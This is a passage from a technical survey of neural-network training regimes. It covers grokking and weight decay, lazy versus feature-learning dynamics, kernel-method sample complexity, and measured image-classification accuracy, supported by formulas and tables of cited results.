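which is 46,000 for s = 100 and λ = 0.0001. Shortly afterwards, the network approaches a solution that favours small weights. For regression, this means the smallest weights that fit the data, or at least weights that satisfy the first-order conditions for being the smallest.

The change can greatly improve accuracy. Lyu and colleagues trained a model to complete a 97 × 97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries. In the kernel phase, such a model fills every missing entry with zero. Their model fitted the known entries in about ten steps but needed around a million to predict the others.

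Leaving the lazy phase can also lower test accuracy. In a task with 32 training examples and a wide margin between classes, the kernel solution reached 100% test accuracy. Longer training favoured sparse weights, which were wrong for this task, and test accuracy fell to nearly 50%. Lyu and colleagues call this "misgrokking".

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) measured the effect of weight decay on modular addition, with ten runs at each strength λ and a learning rate η of 0.001. The last column gives 1/(ηλ), the number of steps weight decay alone would take to shrink a weight to 37% of its size.

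| Weight decay λ | Runs that grokked | Average steps to grok | 1/(ηλ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 10,000 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 3,333 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | 500 |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – | 200 |

Too little weight decay leaves the network where it is, and too much prevents it from learning properly.

Weight decay can also start feature learning by keeping the error above zero. Suppose that the readout has converged on frozen features. By the ridge-regression formula from the first section, the remaining error on the training examples is

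$$y-\Phi a=\lambda\,(\Phi\Phi^{\top}+\lambda I)^{-1}y$$

If the features can fit every example, this error is roughly proportional to the weight decay λ. Without weight decay, the error disappears, and so does the gradient that would change the hidden layer. In Tian's experiment on modular addition, a network with 2,048 units and 2,016 training examples grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without it. His analysis also implies that the gradient that remains after the readout converges vanishes as the network becomes infinitely wide.

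If the features can't fit every example, some error remains even when λ is zero. This may explain why a network trained by Kumar and colleagues grokked on modular addition without weight decay. It had only 100 hidden units for about 476 examples. Even the full linearised model could not have fitted all the data, because the network had 6,900 weights and the examples specified nearly 11,000 output values.

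With cross-entropy the error never reaches zero, so a network can leave the lazy phase even without weight decay. Lyu and colleagues found that test accuracy still reached 100% without weight decay, but gradually. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes the general pattern as fast convergence to the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift among solutions that fit the training data equally well.

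### Grokking without new features

Delayed generalisation doesn't prove that features have changed. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, analyses linear models, whose features are fixed by definition. If such a model has more weights than examples, some combinations of the weights don't affect its outputs on the training data. Once the model has fitted the data, only weight decay acts on these combinations. Their random initial values spoil predictions on new inputs until weight decay has slowly removed them. Without weight decay, this remnant of the initial function would stay in a lazy network's predictions permanently.

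In Kim's fixed-feature model, the delay is proportional to 1/(ηλ) for training without momentum. Kumar and colleagues cite the same inverse relation between delay and weight decay as support for their account, in which weight decay changes the tangent kernel at a rate proportional to λ. Since both accounts predict this relation, the timing alone can't distinguish them. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026), which argues that weight decay does induce feature learning, lists several other fixed-feature models that grok. It uses kernel measurements, among other tests, to distinguish its account from those models.

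Other theories attribute grokking to the size of the weights. In one, the network eventually moves to a solution that generalises because that solution achieves the same loss with smaller weights. Kumar and colleagues give two counterexamples, polynomial regression and modular addition without weight decay, in which the weights grew while the network grokked. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) also finds a model in which delayed generalisation persists without weight decay. The size of the weights often correlates with grokking, but *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes its causal role as unclear.

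The evidence for a lazy start is weakest in transformers. It includes an experiment in which Kumar and colleagues made grokking disappear in a one-layer transformer by lowering α to 0.15. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (Singh, Misra and Orvieto, 2026) shows that this kind of experiment can change more than laziness. The usual rule of dividing the learning rate by α² suits squared error and plain gradient descent, but the transformer used cross-entropy and AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update by the typical size of its gradient. This rescaling already makes the updates almost independent of α, so dividing the learning rate by α² makes their size vary with α. At α = 0.15, the division multiplies the learning rate by 44. AdamW also multiplies weight decay by the learning rate, so weight decay shrinks the weights 44 times as fast.

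When Singh and colleagues followed the α² rule, a larger α delayed generalisation, as Kumar and colleagues had found. When they kept the learning rate fixed, a larger α made the transformer generalise sooner. They also saw the features change substantially throughout training, even while the network was only memorising. Their results concern small transformers learning modular addition and don't affect the polynomial example, where the α² rule is correct. Kumar and colleagues themselves noticed that the transformer's loss soon departed from that of its linearised model, and concluded that a move from lazy to rich training is sufficient for grokking but not necessary.

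### Networks that change early and then settle

Ordinary image classifiers can go through the phases in the opposite order. Fort and colleagues earlier suggested that the tangent kernel changes rapidly in the first few passes through the data and then stays almost fixed, so a rich phase precedes a lazy one. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*, found that the second phase isn't truly lazy. They trained standard image networks on handwritten digits and small photographs, and measured the difference between kernels at different times as one minus their cosine similarity, which ignores changes in overall scale.

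The kernel changed quickly for about 2,000 steps, then kept changing but only within a narrow range. Its distance from a reference point in the second phase grew and then levelled off. Zhou and colleagues call this the cone effect.

To see whether the later movement mattered, they trained a network normally up to some step, then replaced it with its linearised model at that point and continued to step 10,000. Test accuracy was generally higher the later they switched, especially after step 2,000, so small changes to the kernel still improved test accuracy after the large changes were over. They also report a run in which the kernel kept changing with no clear second phase.

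### When a lazy phase protects the random features

A network that starts lazy keeps its random features permanently only if the training error vanishes before they have changed much and nothing else moves the weights afterwards. Both conditions hold for squared error without weight decay or label noise, if the network is over-parameterised and α is large enough.

In other cases the random features remain only if training stops early enough. In the earlier example with s = 100 and λ = 0.0001, stopping at time 10,000 would leave them intact apart from their scale, but stopping at 100,000 would not.

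A network can also keep most of its random features while its predictions stop depending on them, as with the quenched units. If only the activated units contribute to the predictions, keeping the others makes little difference to accuracy on the current task, though they may still matter when the network has to learn another task.

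## Theory of when random features are enough

If the target function depends on hidden structure, such as one direction in a high-dimensional input space, a lazy network has to approximate the function with random features that are not adapted to that structure. A network that learns features can adapt to the structure, but it can also fit its features to noise in the examples or lose directions that it needed.

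Bias and variance measure this trade-off. Suppose we train many networks on the same task, each with its own random training examples and initial weights. The bias is the squared error of their average prediction, and the variance is the average squared distance between the individual predictions and that average. A network's expected squared error is the sum of the two, apart from the error due to noise in the test labels.

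### Different perfect fits to one example

When a network has more weights than examples, many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and the scale of the initial weights affects which one training reaches. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked this out exactly for a diagonal linear network, in which each input coordinate has its own weights:

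$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\beta_i\,x_i,\qquad \beta_i=u_i^2-v_i^2$$

All the weights u_i and v_i start at the same size s. The initial output is therefore zero, and s² acts as the output scale α. (Woodworth and colleagues use the letter α for s itself.)

Suppose the only training example is x = (3, 4) with y = 25. Every β on the line 3β₁ + 4β₂ = 25 fits it perfectly. If s is large, training is lazy. Misiakiewicz and Montanari note that gradient flow on a linearised model ends at the fit whose weights are closest to their starting values. Here that fit is β = (3, 4), which has the smallest ℓ2 norm, √(β₁² + β₂²).

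As s shrinks towards zero, the network instead approaches the fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm, |β₁| + |β₂|. This fit uses only β₂, because the second input coordinate is larger and a unit of β₂ therefore adds more to the output than a unit of β₁. The result is β = (0, 6.25), with an ℓ1 norm of 6.25 compared with 7 for (3, 4).

The two fits differ because α affects how fast each coefficient grows. Under gradient flow, β_i changes at a rate proportional to x_i·√(β_i² + 4α²). If α is large, the square root is almost the same for both coefficients, so they grow in the ratio 3 to 4. If α is small, each coefficient soon grows in proportion to its own size, so the ratio of β₂ to β₁ keeps rising. For a single example the solution is β_i = 2α·sinh(c·x_i), where c is the number that makes the fit exact. The table gives the results and the expected squared error on new inputs whose coordinates are independent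 with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Starting weight s | Fit reached (β₁, β₂) | Error if the truth is (3, 4) | Error if the truth is (0, 6.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (3.00, 4.00) | 0.00 | 14.06 |
| 1 | (2.73, 4.21) | 0.12 | 11.62 |
| 0.1 | (1.12, 5.41) | 5.51 | 1.97 |
| 0.01 | (0.38, 5.96) | 10.71 | 0.23 |
| 0.001 | (0.12, 6.16) | 12.93 | 0.02 |

Every row has zero training error, so the training data can't show which row is best. Lazy training generalises well when the target is dense, meaning that many coordinates matter a little, while rich training does so when it is sparse, meaning that only a few matter.

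The network approaches the sparse fit slowly as s shrinks. To bring β₁ down to 0.01, s would have to be about 0.000006. Woodworth and colleagues show that a polynomially large s is enough to get close to the smallest-ℓ2 fit, but getting close to the smallest-ℓ1 fit requires an exponentially small s. They suggest that experiments may rarely reach the rich limit because the computation would take too long.

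The starting weights can also differ between coordinates. These differences change the fit that a very lazy network reaches, but not the fit reached in the rich limit of very small weights.

If only r of d coefficients are non-zero and the inputs are Gaussian, the smallest-ℓ1 fit generalises well from about r·log d examples, whereas the smallest-ℓ2 fit needs about d. For r = 5 and d = 1,000, that is about 35 examples compared with 1,000, up to constant factors.

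Rich training doesn't always lead to a different fit. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* that a linear network with fully connected layers and a single output favours the same solutions in the lazy and rich regimes. In their own analysis of diagonal networks, they also find tasks on which an intermediate regime generalises best.

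### Quadratic targets and narrow networks

A lazy network can fail even with unlimited data if it has too few units. In *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) studied targets of the form xᵀBx plus a constant, where x is a standard Gaussian input with d coordinates. The eigenvectors of the matrix B are the directions that affect the target, and the eigenvalues give their importance. The networks had quadratic activations.

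They compared full training of the hidden layer with two parts of the linearised model, the random-feature part and the tangent part. With unlimited data, the error of each depends on the ratio of units to input dimensions, N/d:

- The random-feature part can recover only the average importance of all directions, unless the random weights happen to favour the right ones.
- The tangent part fits the target along the directions that the random weight vectors span. If N is at least d, they span the whole space and the error vanishes.
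- The fully trained network fits the N most important directions.

The next table applies their formulas to d = 450, the dimension in their simulations, for two extreme targets. Errors are fractions of the error from always predicting the target's average.

| Target | Model | 45 units | 225 units | 900 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction matters | random-feature part | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
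| | tangent part | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0 |
| | fully trained | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All directions matter equally | random-feature part | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| | tangent part | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| | fully trained | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |

A single unit pointing in the right direction can fit the one-direction target perfectly, so the ratio of the lazy error to the trained error has no upper limit. When the target uses all directions equally, the trained network does no better than the tangent part, because learning one direction is no more useful than learning another.

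Widening the network by any fixed multiple of d doesn't help the random-feature part fit the one-direction target. Drawing the weights from a distribution that favours the directions in B would help, but this requires knowing those directions in advance.

The proof that full training beats the tangent part applies only when N is below d. Ghorbani and colleagues expect the gap to persist in wider networks for polynomials of higher degree, which the tangent part cannot learn if N is only proportional to d. They also proved similar results for classifying two Gaussian clusters, where they showed that better networks exist but did not prove that training finds them.

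### Finding one direction among many

Even an infinitely wide lazy network, which is a kernel method with infinitely many random features, can need far more training examples than a network that learns features.

The reason is that the random weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so in the infinite-width limit the kernel depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. The kernel therefore treats all directions alike. Even if the target is a quadratic function of one direction, the kernel method has to estimate all the coefficients of a general quadratic function of the input coordinates. In d dimensions there are about d²/2 of these. The number is about d³/6 for polynomials of degree 3 and about d⁴/24 for degree 4.

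*When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) gives a precise result for kernel ridge regression. If the d-dimensional inputs vary equally in all directions and the number of examples lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), the method learns the part of the target that a polynomial of degree ℓ can express, and almost nothing else.

Take d = 100 and a target that is a ReLU of one coordinate. A linear function captures 73% of the target's variance, and a quadratic captures 97%. The cubic part is zero, so the next improvement comes at degree 4. Counting coefficients gives a rough idea of the examples required:

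| What the kernel method has learned | Coefficients to estimate | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Linear part | 100 | 27% |
| Quadratic part | 5,050 | 3.3% |
| Part of degree 4 | 4.4 million | 1.4% |

A direction in 100 dimensions takes only 99 numbers to specify. A network with one hidden unit that learns its direction needs about d·log d examples, or 460 when d = 100, again up to a constant factor. The kernel method's error does not go to zero at any sample size that grows like a fixed power of d, because some higher-degree part of the target function remains unlearned.

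This argument applies to kernels and to targets with such hidden structure. It gives no reason to expect feature learning to help when only the target's simple polynomial part matters, or when the target depends on every input direction.

### Inputs that vary most where the target does

Real inputs rarely vary equally in all directions, and this can bring the performance of kernel methods much closer to that of trained networks. In images, for example, most of the variation is in coarse patterns of light and dark, and the label mostly depends on the same patterns.

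The 2020 paper by Ghorbani and colleagues models this with inputs that have d₀ signal coordinates with variance r² and d − d₀ noise coordinates with variance 1. The target depends only on the signal coordinates. Kernel ridge regression then behaves as if the input had an effective dimension of

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\max\left(d_0,\;\frac{d}{r^2}\right)$$

A larger variance in the signal coordinates makes them dominate the angles between inputs, so that the kernel's notion of similarity comes to reflect the differences that matter for the target. With d = 10,000 and d₀ = 10, a quadratic target needs the following numbers of examples, ignoring constants and logarithms:

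| Standard deviation r of the signal coordinates | Effective dimension | Examples for a quadratic target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 32 or more | 10 | 100 |

At the bottom of the table, random features do nearly as well as they would if someone had removed the irrelevant coordinates beforehand. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this idea by adding noise to the fine detail of clothing images, and kernel methods lost accuracy much faster than trained networks. The model is a simplification because it assumes the signal lies in a flat subspace, whereas the structure of real images is probably curved.

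Fixed features can also suffice for tasks that seem to require feature learning. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) reports training lazy random-feature networks on in-context linear regression, where each input contains a few solved examples of a new regression problem and a question about it. The networks first moved towards a solution that works for new problems. With further training, after about ten million inputs, they drifted towards memorising the problems in the training data, and their predictions got worse even though their features stayed fixed.

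### The cost of a finite random draw

A real network has a finite width, so its kernel differs from the infinite-width kernel by a random amount that depends on the initial weights. The number of random features needed to make this difference harmless depends on the amount of data. The bound by Rahimi and Recht from the first section, 1/√n + 1/√N, suggests about as many features as examples. *Random Feature Neural Networks for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) cites a sharper result for ridge regression. Under certain assumptions, about √n·log n random features are enough for the excess error to shrink like 1/√n. With 10,000 examples, that is about 920 features instead of 10,000. But the excess error is measured relative to the best function available to the kernel, so the total error can still be large if the kernel doesn't suit the task.

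*The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* measured how much error finite width adds when the hidden weights also train. ReLU networks up to 1,000 units wide learned polynomials of the input's projection onto a single direction. Each setting used 400 networks, one for each pairing of 20 random training sets with 20 random initialisations. On this task, the squared error of an infinitely wide lazy network falls like 1/n², where n is the number of training examples. Finite lazy networks matched this error on small training sets but had higher error on larger ones.

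A lazy network of width N starts to fall behind its infinite-width limit at roughly √N training examples. Random fluctuations in its tangent kernel have a variance proportional to 1/N, which keeps the error from falling much below about 1/N. The infinite-width error, about 1/n² for n examples, reaches that level when n is about √N, or about 32 for a width of 1,000. Quadrupling the width therefore only doubles this threshold. The constants depend on the task, but this scaling means that initial weights can limit even a network whose width is much larger than its number of training examples.

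Averaging the predictions of several networks with different initial weights removes most of this error. If the initial weights are drawn independently, averaging 20 networks cuts the variance to a twentieth of a single network's and leaves the bias unchanged. In the experiments, this brought the error of lazy networks close to that of the infinitely wide network. Averaging also makes it possible to estimate the bias, and the gap between single and averaged networks showed that most of the variance came from the initial weights, not the choice of training set.

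Feature learning also reduces the variance. As with silent alignment, each trained network was about as accurate as kernel regression with its final tangent kernel. A smaller output scale α aligned that kernel better with the target, so random fluctuations in other directions affected the predictions less. Rich networks therefore had lower variance, which limited their accuracy only at larger sample sizes, and they gained less from averaging. At intermediate training-set sizes, they even beat the infinitely wide lazy network. With enough data, however, they too did worse than it, because their error levelled off while its error kept falling like 1/n².

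### Noise in the directions that don't matter

Feature learning can also add variance. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (Demir and Doğan, 2026) splits each hidden weight vector into a part aligned with the directions that determine the target and a perpendicular complement. With 300 units, 300 input dimensions and a target that depends on one direction, the network has 90,000 hidden weights, but the aligned part has only one number per unit. The complement contains no information about the target, but training does not necessarily leave it as harmless random noise.

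In their setting, the network has a mean-field factor of 1/N, the inputs are standard Gaussian, and each step of stochastic gradient descent uses one new example. Write g for the part of the input perpendicular to the target's directions. The complement of unit j then changes by

$$-\frac{\eta}{N}\,e\,a_j\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x)\,g$$

where η is the learning rate and e is the network's error on the example. The vector g is random and has nothing to do with the target, but it is the same for every unit. The amount each unit receives also depends on the error e, which all units share and which depends on the target. Over many steps, the random vectors g point in different directions, but the pattern of amounts across the units partly repeats. The complements of different units therefore become correlated.

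The correlation matters because the readout averages over units. If 300 units each have independent noise of size 1, their average has noise of about 0.06. If they all share the same noise, the average still has noise of size 1. Demir and Doğan prove that, in a close approximation to the network, the test error is the sum of a bias, an ordinary variance and an extra variance caused by the shared pattern, which they call variance inflation.

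In a simulation with 1,000 units and 1,000 input dimensions, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between different units' complements grew from at most about 4 to 63 over 2,000 steps. The shared pattern accounted for only 5.5% of the complement's total size but was 40% as large as the aligned part. These spikes differ from the single spike that one large gradient step produces, which points towards the target and helps.

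Demir and Doğan then tested what happens when the complement keeps its random directions. They trained four versions of a ReLU network with 300 units to imitate a tanh function of one input direction, for 6,000 steps:

- With frozen random features, the network had the highest final test error.
- One very large gradient step on the hidden layer, followed by training only the readout, did better.
- Ordinary training of both layers did better still, though it was slower at first.
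- Training the readout, the aligned part and the lengths of the complements, while freezing the complements' directions, gave the lowest error.

The last two versions learned the target's direction at about the same speed, so the gain came from the irrelevant part. In a further test, Demir and Doğan also froze the complements' lengths and forced the aligned part to be proportional to the readout. Test error hardly changed, although the number of trainable parameters fell from 90,300 to 301.

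On this task, it was therefore best to keep nearly all of the random weights and train only the small part that matters. The experiment does not show that the shared pattern was the cause, because ordinary training also made the complements longer, and freezing their directions prevented this too. The theorems require smooth activation functions, while the freezing experiment used ReLU units and showed each example only once. The method also requires knowing the target's direction in advance, so it is a diagnostic tool, not a training recipe. Demir and Doğan suggest training a low-rank update on top of frozen random features as a practical counterpart.

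### When an early gradient step trades bias for variance

Under ridge regression, a small amount of feature learning lowers the bias and raises the variance. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, work out when the drop in bias outweighs the rise in variance. They train an infinitely wide network without activation functions for one gradient step, then use the features of one layer for kernel ridge regression.

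The task has n examples in d input dimensions, with ψ = n/d below 1. The inputs have variance 1 in every direction except one, called the spike, where the variance is 1 + γ. The target is a linear function of the input plus noise of variance σ², and ρ is the cosine of the angle between the target's direction and the spike.

If K is the matrix of inner products between the training inputs, divided by d, then the kernel of layer ℓ after the step is

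$$K+\frac{\eta^2\,d_\ell}{n^2}\,K\,y\,y^{\top}K,\qquad d_\ell=1^2+2^2+\dots+\ell^2$$

The added term is built from the labels y and grows quickly with depth, since d_ℓ is 1 in the first layer and 385 in the tenth. The step has a lasting effect at large d only if η²·d_ℓ is comparable to d. With d = 1,000, this requires a learning rate η of about 32 in the first layer but only 1.6 in the tenth.

In this linear model, predictions with the new kernel equal those of ridge regression on the original features, multiplied by a number c that is at least 1 and doesn't depend on the input. Without a ridge penalty, c is exactly 1 and feature learning has no effect on the predictions.

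Multiplying by c can help because ridge regression shrinks predictions unevenly. It shrinks them most along low-variance input directions, which suppresses noise, but a strong penalty also shrinks them along high-variance directions, where the signal may be. Multiplying by c restores the predictions along high-variance directions, while those along low-variance directions stay smaller than they would be without a penalty. The best model with a gradient step therefore uses a stronger penalty than the best model without one. The multiplication lowers bias by undoing unwanted shrinkage but raises variance by magnifying the remaining noise.

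To state when the step helps, let q = (1 + γψ)/(1 − ψ). Bhandarkar and Hanin prove that the step beats the best-tuned ridge regression on the original features whenever

$$q^2\;<\;\gamma(1+\gamma)\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sigma^2}\;<\;q^3$$

The fraction ρ²/σ² is a signal-to-noise ratio, which is large if the target lines up with the spike and the labels have little noise. For half as many examples as dimensions (ψ = 0.5), q is 2 + γ, and the condition sets these limits on the ratio:

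| Spike strength γ | Lower limit for ρ²/σ² | Upper limit for ρ²/σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 15.7 |
| 100 | 1.03 | 105 |

With ρ = 0.6 and σ² = 0.25, the ratio is 1.44. One gradient step is guaranteed to help if γ is 10, but not if γ is 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the step may also help outside these limits. Below the lower limit, the step makes predictions worse if the ridge penalty is small.

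If the inputs have no spike, or if the spike is perpendicular to the target, ordinary ridge regression with λ = σ² does at least as well as any choice of learning rate and penalty. Random features are then as good as any this procedure can produce.

Different targets explain why this seems to contradict the 2020 result of Ghorbani and colleagues, where a spike aligned with the target narrowed the gap between kernel methods and trained networks. When the target is a nonlinear function of one direction, a kernel method needs far too many examples without a spike, and the spike removes much of that disadvantage. When the target is linear, the kernel method has no such disadvantage, and the spike makes it possible for one gradient step to help. The activation function also matters. In the nonlinear two-layer networks of Ba and colleagues, a single large step can beat fixed random features even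 if the inputs vary equally in all directions.

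## Measured test accuracy from lazy to strongly feature-learning networks

In theory, random features are enough when the target is smooth or depends on many input directions, and feature learning helps when the target depends on a few hidden directions. It is hard to tell in advance which kind of target an image classifier has to learn, so researchers have to compare the two experimentally, and their results conflict. Feature learning has mostly improved accuracy in convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, but has often reduced it in fully connected networks. In a 2026 study, the most accurate networks were between the lazy and strongly feature-learning extremes.

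### Linearised convolutional networks

In the best-known comparison, from 2019, Chizat and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. They first trained a VGG-11, a network with eleven layers of weights, at output scales α from 1 to 10 million. As α grew, test accuracy dropped and then levelled off, while more units kept their initial on/off states.

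They then tried to get better results from lazy training. They made the VGG-11 eight times as wide and a ResNet-18 (a residual network with 18 layers) seven times as wide, and set α to 10 million. The on/off states of these networks stayed the same throughout training. For comparison, Chizat and colleagues listed two older methods that fit a linear classifier to fixed features:

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
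|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Hand-designed features, linear classifier | – | 82.3% |
| Random features, linear classifier | – | 84.2% |
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| ResNet-18, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |

Linearisation lowered test accuracy by 28 percentage points for the VGG and 34 for the ResNet. The linearised networks also did badly on their training data, even though they had far more weights than examples and so should have been able to fit every one.

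Chizat and colleagues traced this failure to poor conditioning, meaning that the tangent kernel's eigenvalues differ widely in size. They computed the kernel on 500 images with ten outputs each, which gives 5,000 error patterns, each with its own eigenvalue. The ten largest eigenvalues were about an order of magnitude above the rest, which fell roughly as 1/i, where i is the pattern's rank. The 1,000th pattern therefore takes about ten times as long to learn as the 100th. Larger steps don't solve the problem, because the largest eigenvalues would make training unstable. Images made of random pixels gave a similar spectrum, so the cause seems to be the architecture rather than the photographs.

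The lazy network that reached 61.7% was therefore still far from fitting its data, and a better-conditioned one could do better. Chizat and colleagues cite a linearised convolutional network, designed to avoid poor conditioning, that reached 77.4% without data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). That is still 12 points below the standard VGG, which was trained with augmentation.

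The two older methods don't learn features either, yet they beat the linearised networks by more than 20 points. The standard VGG was only 5.5 points ahead of the better of them. Most of the 28-point gap between the two VGGs therefore reflects the linearised network's particular fixed features and how slowly training could fit them.

The gap also depends on the amount of data. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, compared a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with kernel regression using its initial tangent kernel. The two had similar test errors up to about 10,000 training images, and the network had lower error only beyond that.

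### Fully connected networks on images

The opposite result also dates from 2019. Geiger and colleagues repeated their clothing-image experiment on several other image datasets, again with two classes and 10,000 training examples. They stopped a run only when the network classified every training example correctly by a set margin, so a slow start could not disadvantage the feature-learning networks.

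Lazy training gave lower test error than feature learning on handwritten digits, handwritten letters, clothing images and CIFAR-10. On clothing images, this held for networks with three hidden layers and with nine. Lazy training still had lower error when Geiger and colleagues averaged the predictions of 20 networks with different random starts, so random variation between starts doesn't explain the difference.

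Two changes removed or reversed lazy training's advantage. Feature learning matched or slightly outperformed lazy training when each digit image was reduced to its first ten principal components (the directions in which the images vary most). Feature learning was also more accurate on CIFAR-10 when the network was convolutional with four hidden layers. On clothing images, the convolutional network did best in a narrow range of intermediate output scales.

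Petrini, Cagnetta and colleagues confirmed the result for very wide fully connected networks in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (2022). They computed the infinite-width tangent kernel exactly for the lazy regime, and averaged networks with 1,000 units per layer over different random starts for the feature-learning regime. The lazy networks did better on digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10, with training sets ranging from about a hundred to over ten thousand examples.

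A small experiment seems to contradict this. In *Disentangling Rich Dynamics from Feature Learning*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) trained a four-layer fully connected network on 1,000 images of digits, dividing the targets by an output scale of 0.2, 2 or 20. All three networks fitted the training data perfectly. Their test accuracies were 92.7%, 92.4% and 88.3% respectively, so the richest network, at scale 0.2, did best.

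But none of these networks was lazy. The centred kernel alignment between the feature kernels before and after training was below 0.07 in all three, whereas it would be close to 1 in a lazy network. The experiment therefore compared degrees of feature learning, and a much larger output scale might have given a different result.

### Why sparse features can hurt

Petrini and colleagues blame the sparsity of the learned features. With small initial weights, the units of a two-layer network gather in a limited number of directions, at most about as many as there are training examples. Such sparse features are poorly suited to a target that varies smoothly or hardly at all over the input space.

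When the inputs lie on a circle and the target is constant, a finite sum of ReLU units without biases can't match the target all the way round, because the sum is piecewise linear in the input. Eight equally strong units spaced evenly round the circle add up to a function that varies by 8%, while units pointing in all directions add up to an exact constant. A lazy network keeps its units spread out, so its predictions are smoother than those of a network whose units point in only a few directions.

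Petrini and colleagues worked out how much this matters for random target functions on a sphere in d dimensions. A number ν_t measures the target's smoothness, with larger values for smoother targets. The test error shrinks like n^−β, where n is the number of training examples and

$$\beta_{\text{lazy}}=\frac{\min\{2(d-1)+4\nu,\;2\nu_t\}}{d-1},\qquad \beta_{\text{feature}}=\frac{\min\{d+2,\;2\nu_t\}}{d-1}$$

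Here ν is 1/2 for the tangent kernel and 3/2 for the feature kernel, which applies when only the readout is trained. The table gives results for d = 10.

| Method | β, very smooth target (ν_t = 12) | Error reduction from doubling the data | β, rough target (ν_t = 2) | Error reduction from doubling the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the readout trains | 2.67 | 6.3-fold | 0.44 | 1.4-fold |
| Lazy, all weights train | 2.22 | 4.7-fold | 0.44 | 1.4-fold |
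| Feature learning | 1.33 | 2.5-fold | 0.44 | 1.4-fold |

On the smooth target, the network whose random features stay fixed does best because its kernel is the smoothest. On the rough target, all three networks improve at the same rate. The derivation relies on asymptotic arguments, which Petrini and colleagues checked numerically. It also assumes that the feature-learning network reaches the sparsest kind of solution.

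For images, Petrini and colleagues connect smoothness to stability under small deformations. Slightly stretching or shifting a picture doesn't change what it shows, so a good classifier's output should barely change either. Earlier work had found that this stability correlates strongly with test accuracy across architectures, and that fully connected networks lose stability during training. Petrini and colleagues found that these networks lose much less of it in the lazy regime.

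This makes sparsity a plausible cause, as they say. The evidence for images is still correlational, because feature-learning networks differ from lazy ones in many ways besides their stability under deformation.

### An optimum between the extremes

The most systematic recent measurements come from Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*. To find how much feature learning is best, they trained four convolutional networks (VGG-19 and ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers) on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of photographs in 100 classes. All four networks were far from linear models.

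They varied the output scale α, which they call c, and for each α tried several values of η, setting the learning rate to η/α. The usual rule divides by α² instead, but because they varied η separately, their grid also covers other combinations. They trained each network for 80 passes through the data with three random seeds. To make the comparison fair, they discarded every setting in which any seed failed to reach 99% training accuracy.

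In all four networks, test accuracy was highest at an intermediate output scale α. It fell when α was larger, as earlier work had found, but also when α was smaller. On CIFAR-100, one network's best accuracy at the default α = 1 was 53.57%, even after tuning the learning rate, compared with 59.76% at α = 1/16.

The strongly feature-learning networks reached their peak accuracy within the 80 passes and got worse with further training, so they were not simply undertrained. Yeom and colleagues identified this peak using the test images, which makes the accuracies slightly optimistic. The best output scale was the same when they instead held out a fifth of the training data and stopped each run at its lowest loss on that data.

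A badly chosen scale reduced accuracy more on harder data, in this case pictures that varied in more dimensions. Yeom and colleagues generated pictures of ten dog breeds with a network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. They set some of the numbers to zero to control how many dimensions the pictures varied in. They compared 32, 64 and 128 dimensions, using 8,000 training pictures each time.

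The experiments used plain stochastic gradient descent, without momentum, data augmentation, weight decay or a learning-rate schedule. Networks trained with these techniques may have a different optimum or gain less from finding it. The experiments also didn't include transformers.

### Over-alignment and over-fitting

Yeom and colleagues explain the optimum with a two-layer ReLU network that has to separate two classes of points. One class is centred at s, a vector of length 1, and the other at −s, both with Gaussian noise of size σ in every direction. The best possible classifier checks which side of the plane perpendicular to s a point lies on.

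With small initial weights, the units turn early in training towards the average of the training examples in their class, as in the alignment phase described earlier. Smaller initial weights bring the units closer to this average. But with finitely many noisy examples, the average doesn't point exactly along s. The direction the network finally uses lies within a cone around the average, and the cone is narrower when the initial weights are smaller.

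The amount by which the network's error exceeds the lowest possible error then has two parts:

- *Over-alignment* is the extra error of the best direction in the cone, compared with s. It grows as the cone narrows, because a narrow cone may not contain s.
- *Over-fitting* is the extra error of the network's actual direction, compared with the best direction in the cone. It tends to grow as the cone widens, because a wide cone contains many bad directions.

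Suppose σ = 0.5 and the average of the training examples is 30° from s. The best possible error is 2.3%, and the errors achievable within the cone are as follows.

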